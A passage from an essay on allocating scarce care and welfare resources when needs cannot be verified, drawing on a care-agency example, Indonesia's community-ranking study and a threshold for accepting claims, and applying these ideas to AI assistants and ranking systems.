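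This also removes most of the paternalism. The agency no longer has to send a carer to wash Ana against her wishes, or favour washing over the park when everyone would choose the park. It still gives more hours for trouble with dressing than for loneliness, but that reflects a judgement, like Scanlon's, about what Ana can claim from Ben and Cleo. She remains free to act on her own view of what is good for her.

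In Feeding America's auctions, the charity sets each food bank's budget and the food bank decides how to spend it. These auctions are the best evidence that dividing decisions this way can work on a large scale. A client too exhausted to choose could take a standard package and change it if she wants.

Ben can still exaggerate by fumbling with his buttons, and free choice makes this more tempting. A man who can wash himself gains little from three extra hours of being washed, but he would gain more from three extra hours of company, and more still from their value in cash. So the more freely people can spend their share, the more carefully the agency has to check their claims. People also have a reason to exaggerate when a popular kind of help runs short. If everybody wants a visit at six in the evening, Ben has a reason to say that no other time will do. The agency could count an evening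 hour as an hour and a half, so that the slot uses up more of his share.

A harder case is Scanlon's man with the monument, who goes hungry if the agency gives him enough to eat properly and he spends it on stone. This costs other people no more than his food would have, so they have little ground for stopping him. But if the agency feeds him again next week, it has in effect helped pay for his monument, and if it doesn't, it has to let him starve. A planner could avoid the choice by providing a basic minimum in kind and letting people spend only the rest freely, though this would bring back some of the paternalism.

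The design is weakest when the standard misses a need. If Ana's pain is invisible and the nurse gives her a 1, each client gets 4 hours. With free choice of form, the total is 9.66, almost as high as when the nurse was right and nobody could choose. But Ana is still 1.88 units worse off than she would be with 8 hours in a form she hadn't chosen, while Ben and Cleo are better off. Choosing the form of her 4 hours doesn't make up for the hours she didn't get. An agency that uses this design needs some way for her to object. It could use the costly-verification rule, keeping some hours in reserve and doing a fuller assessment when there is a strong claim that the standard has missed something.

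### Neighbours who rank each other

Neighbors may know things that a nurse doesn't, such as that Ana's curtains stay closed until two in the afternoon, or that a family with a large house has had no income since the father fell ill.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested this kind of knowledge with Indonesia's statistics office in 640 villages. In a randomly chosen third, officials used a poverty score based on 49 facts about each household. In another third, villagers met and agreed on a ranking of households from poorest to most well-off. The remaining villages used a hybrid method. Villagers ranked households in the same way, but a facilitator told them beforehand that officials would check the poorest-ranked households, and officials then used the poverty score to choose among those.

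The researchers had already surveyed households' consumption, so they could count how often, under each method, people above the poverty line received money or people below it were refused.

| | Poverty score | Village meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Correlation with measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with people's rating of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
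| Complaints to the village head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Cost per village, including villagers' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The meetings were slightly less accurate than the score, although the difference was marginally significant. Most of the extra mistakes involved people near the poverty line, and the meetings did at least as well at finding the very poorest. In simulations of a larger programme, the choice of method made no significant difference to poverty. None of the methods was very good, since even the score missed about half of the poor.

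People liked the meetings much better. Village heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate where villages held meetings than where officials used the score, and villagers wanted fewer changes to the list. Alatas and colleagues think the villagers had a different idea of poverty rather than worse information. They ranked widows as poorer than other households with the same consumption. The villagers' rankings also came closer to how people rated themselves, so a planner who won't accept Ana's testimony about her hardship may get nearer to her own view of it by asking her neighbours than by counting her possessions.

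To test whether powerful families would take the money, the researchers had some villages invite only a handful of local leaders and others invite everyone. The error rates were the same. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get money through the meetings than through the score, whatever their income. Fatigue was a bigger problem. The average meeting took an hour and 40 minutes, and villagers made fewer mistakes about the first households they discussed than about those they reached in the second half.

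But each household stood to make a one-time gain of only about $3, a little more than a day's wage. Neighbours might not be as honest if six years of payments were at stake. If Ana, Ben and Cleo had to rank each other every week, with 8 hours for the neediest and 2 for each of the others, Ben and Cleo could agree to take turns being ranked neediest. Ana would never get more than 2 hours, and the total benefit would be 5.55, lower than when Ben and Cleo both wrote 10. Such a deal would be harder to arrange in a village of 54 households, but a large family could still try.

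Even without a deal, prejudice can lead neighbours to rank an unpopular family as richer than it is. An average over hundreds of villages can look reassuring even if this happens in some of them, and the family can hardly appeal to the people who ranked it. The penalty on leaders' relatives may also have been unfair to those who were poor. Neighbours are better placed to judge poverty than pain, and Ana may not want them to discuss whether she can wash herself. In Indonesia, the hybrid of the two methods was no more accurate than the meetings, cost nearly twice as much and led to more complaints. A cheaper safeguard would be to keep the neighbours' ranking and let anyone who disputes their place ask for an outside assessment.

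### Who loses if the claim is false

Ana's preference for evening visits and Ben's claim to need four times as many hours are both testimony, but a planner has reason to treat them differently. If Ana is wrong or lying about the evenings, she alone has a worse week. If Ben is lying, Ana and Cleo lose care. A planner can take account of this by accepting a claim when

p > L / (B + L)

where p is the probability that the claim is true, B is the good that accepting it does on balance if it is true, and L is the harm to others if it is false. When nobody else can lose, L is zero and the planner should accept any claim that might be true. For Ben's claim to a weight of 4, B is 1.90 and L is 2.03, so the agency should accept it if it is more than about 52% likely to be true. If the agency also counted the 0.98 that Ben gains by lying, the threshold would fall to about 36%.

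Either way, p depends on the rule. Once people learn that the agency accepts such claims, more of them will make false ones, and p will fall. So when others bear the cost, the agency can't decide case by case how much to believe, and needs one of the protections described above.

This division suits AI systems well, because the same model can serve one person and also rank thousands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system serving one person should follow the ideal of a good assistant, while systems that serve many should follow negotiated norms. If a user says that a migraine is making it impossible to read, a good assistant will shorten its answers without asking for a doctor's letter, since the worst result of believing an exaggeration here is a short answer.

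Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes close to this division. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best across all of them. Claude should therefore refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can grant others even if most senders mean badly, because little harm could follow. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting the user's choice. Claude should also be warier of an unverified message that would loosen its restrictions than of one asking it to be more careful, much as the care agency can believe Ana when she turns down help. These passages cover what Claude should do for the person writing to it, but not how to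 rank people who compete for the same hours.

A system that ranks 5,000 applicants for housing can't accept testimony so readily, because moving one applicant up moves someone else down. In Lukk's experiment, an unproven sentence about treatment changed how much money the models gave people. A safer arrangement would use two models. One would read each applicant's account and decide whom a caseworker should visit and what to look for. The other would have no access to the accounts and would rank applicants using only what caseworkers and records had confirmed. Testimony would then prompt a check but not determine the allocation, as in Ben-Porath and colleagues' rule. The arrangement would share that rule's weakness, because a need that couldn't be confirmed would not affect the ranking.

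The two roles can also overlap. If Ben asks his assistant to write to the care agency, his claim is no longer private, and the assistant's fluent prose may make a mild ache sound like agony. The assistant could reasonably pass on what he says as his own account, but it shouldn't vouch for it or add symptoms he hasn't mentioned. If every applicant has such help, the agency will learn very little about need from a moving letter, which is another reason to keep letters out of the ranking.

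It is not always clear who bears the burden of a choice or claim. When Ana refuses a carer, her sister has to wash her instead, though the refusal seems to affect only Ana. A false claim on a national budget costs each taxpayer too little to notice, but a million such claims would be expensive. A planner should therefore ask what would happen if everyone in the same position made the claim, not just what one claim costs.

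Deferring to people about themselves also fails those who ask for too little. A client who has lived with pain for so long that she calls it normal will say she is fine, and a planner who follows the rule will believe her, because only she loses if she is wrong. The planner can respect her answer and still tell her what help others in her condition receive, then ask again.
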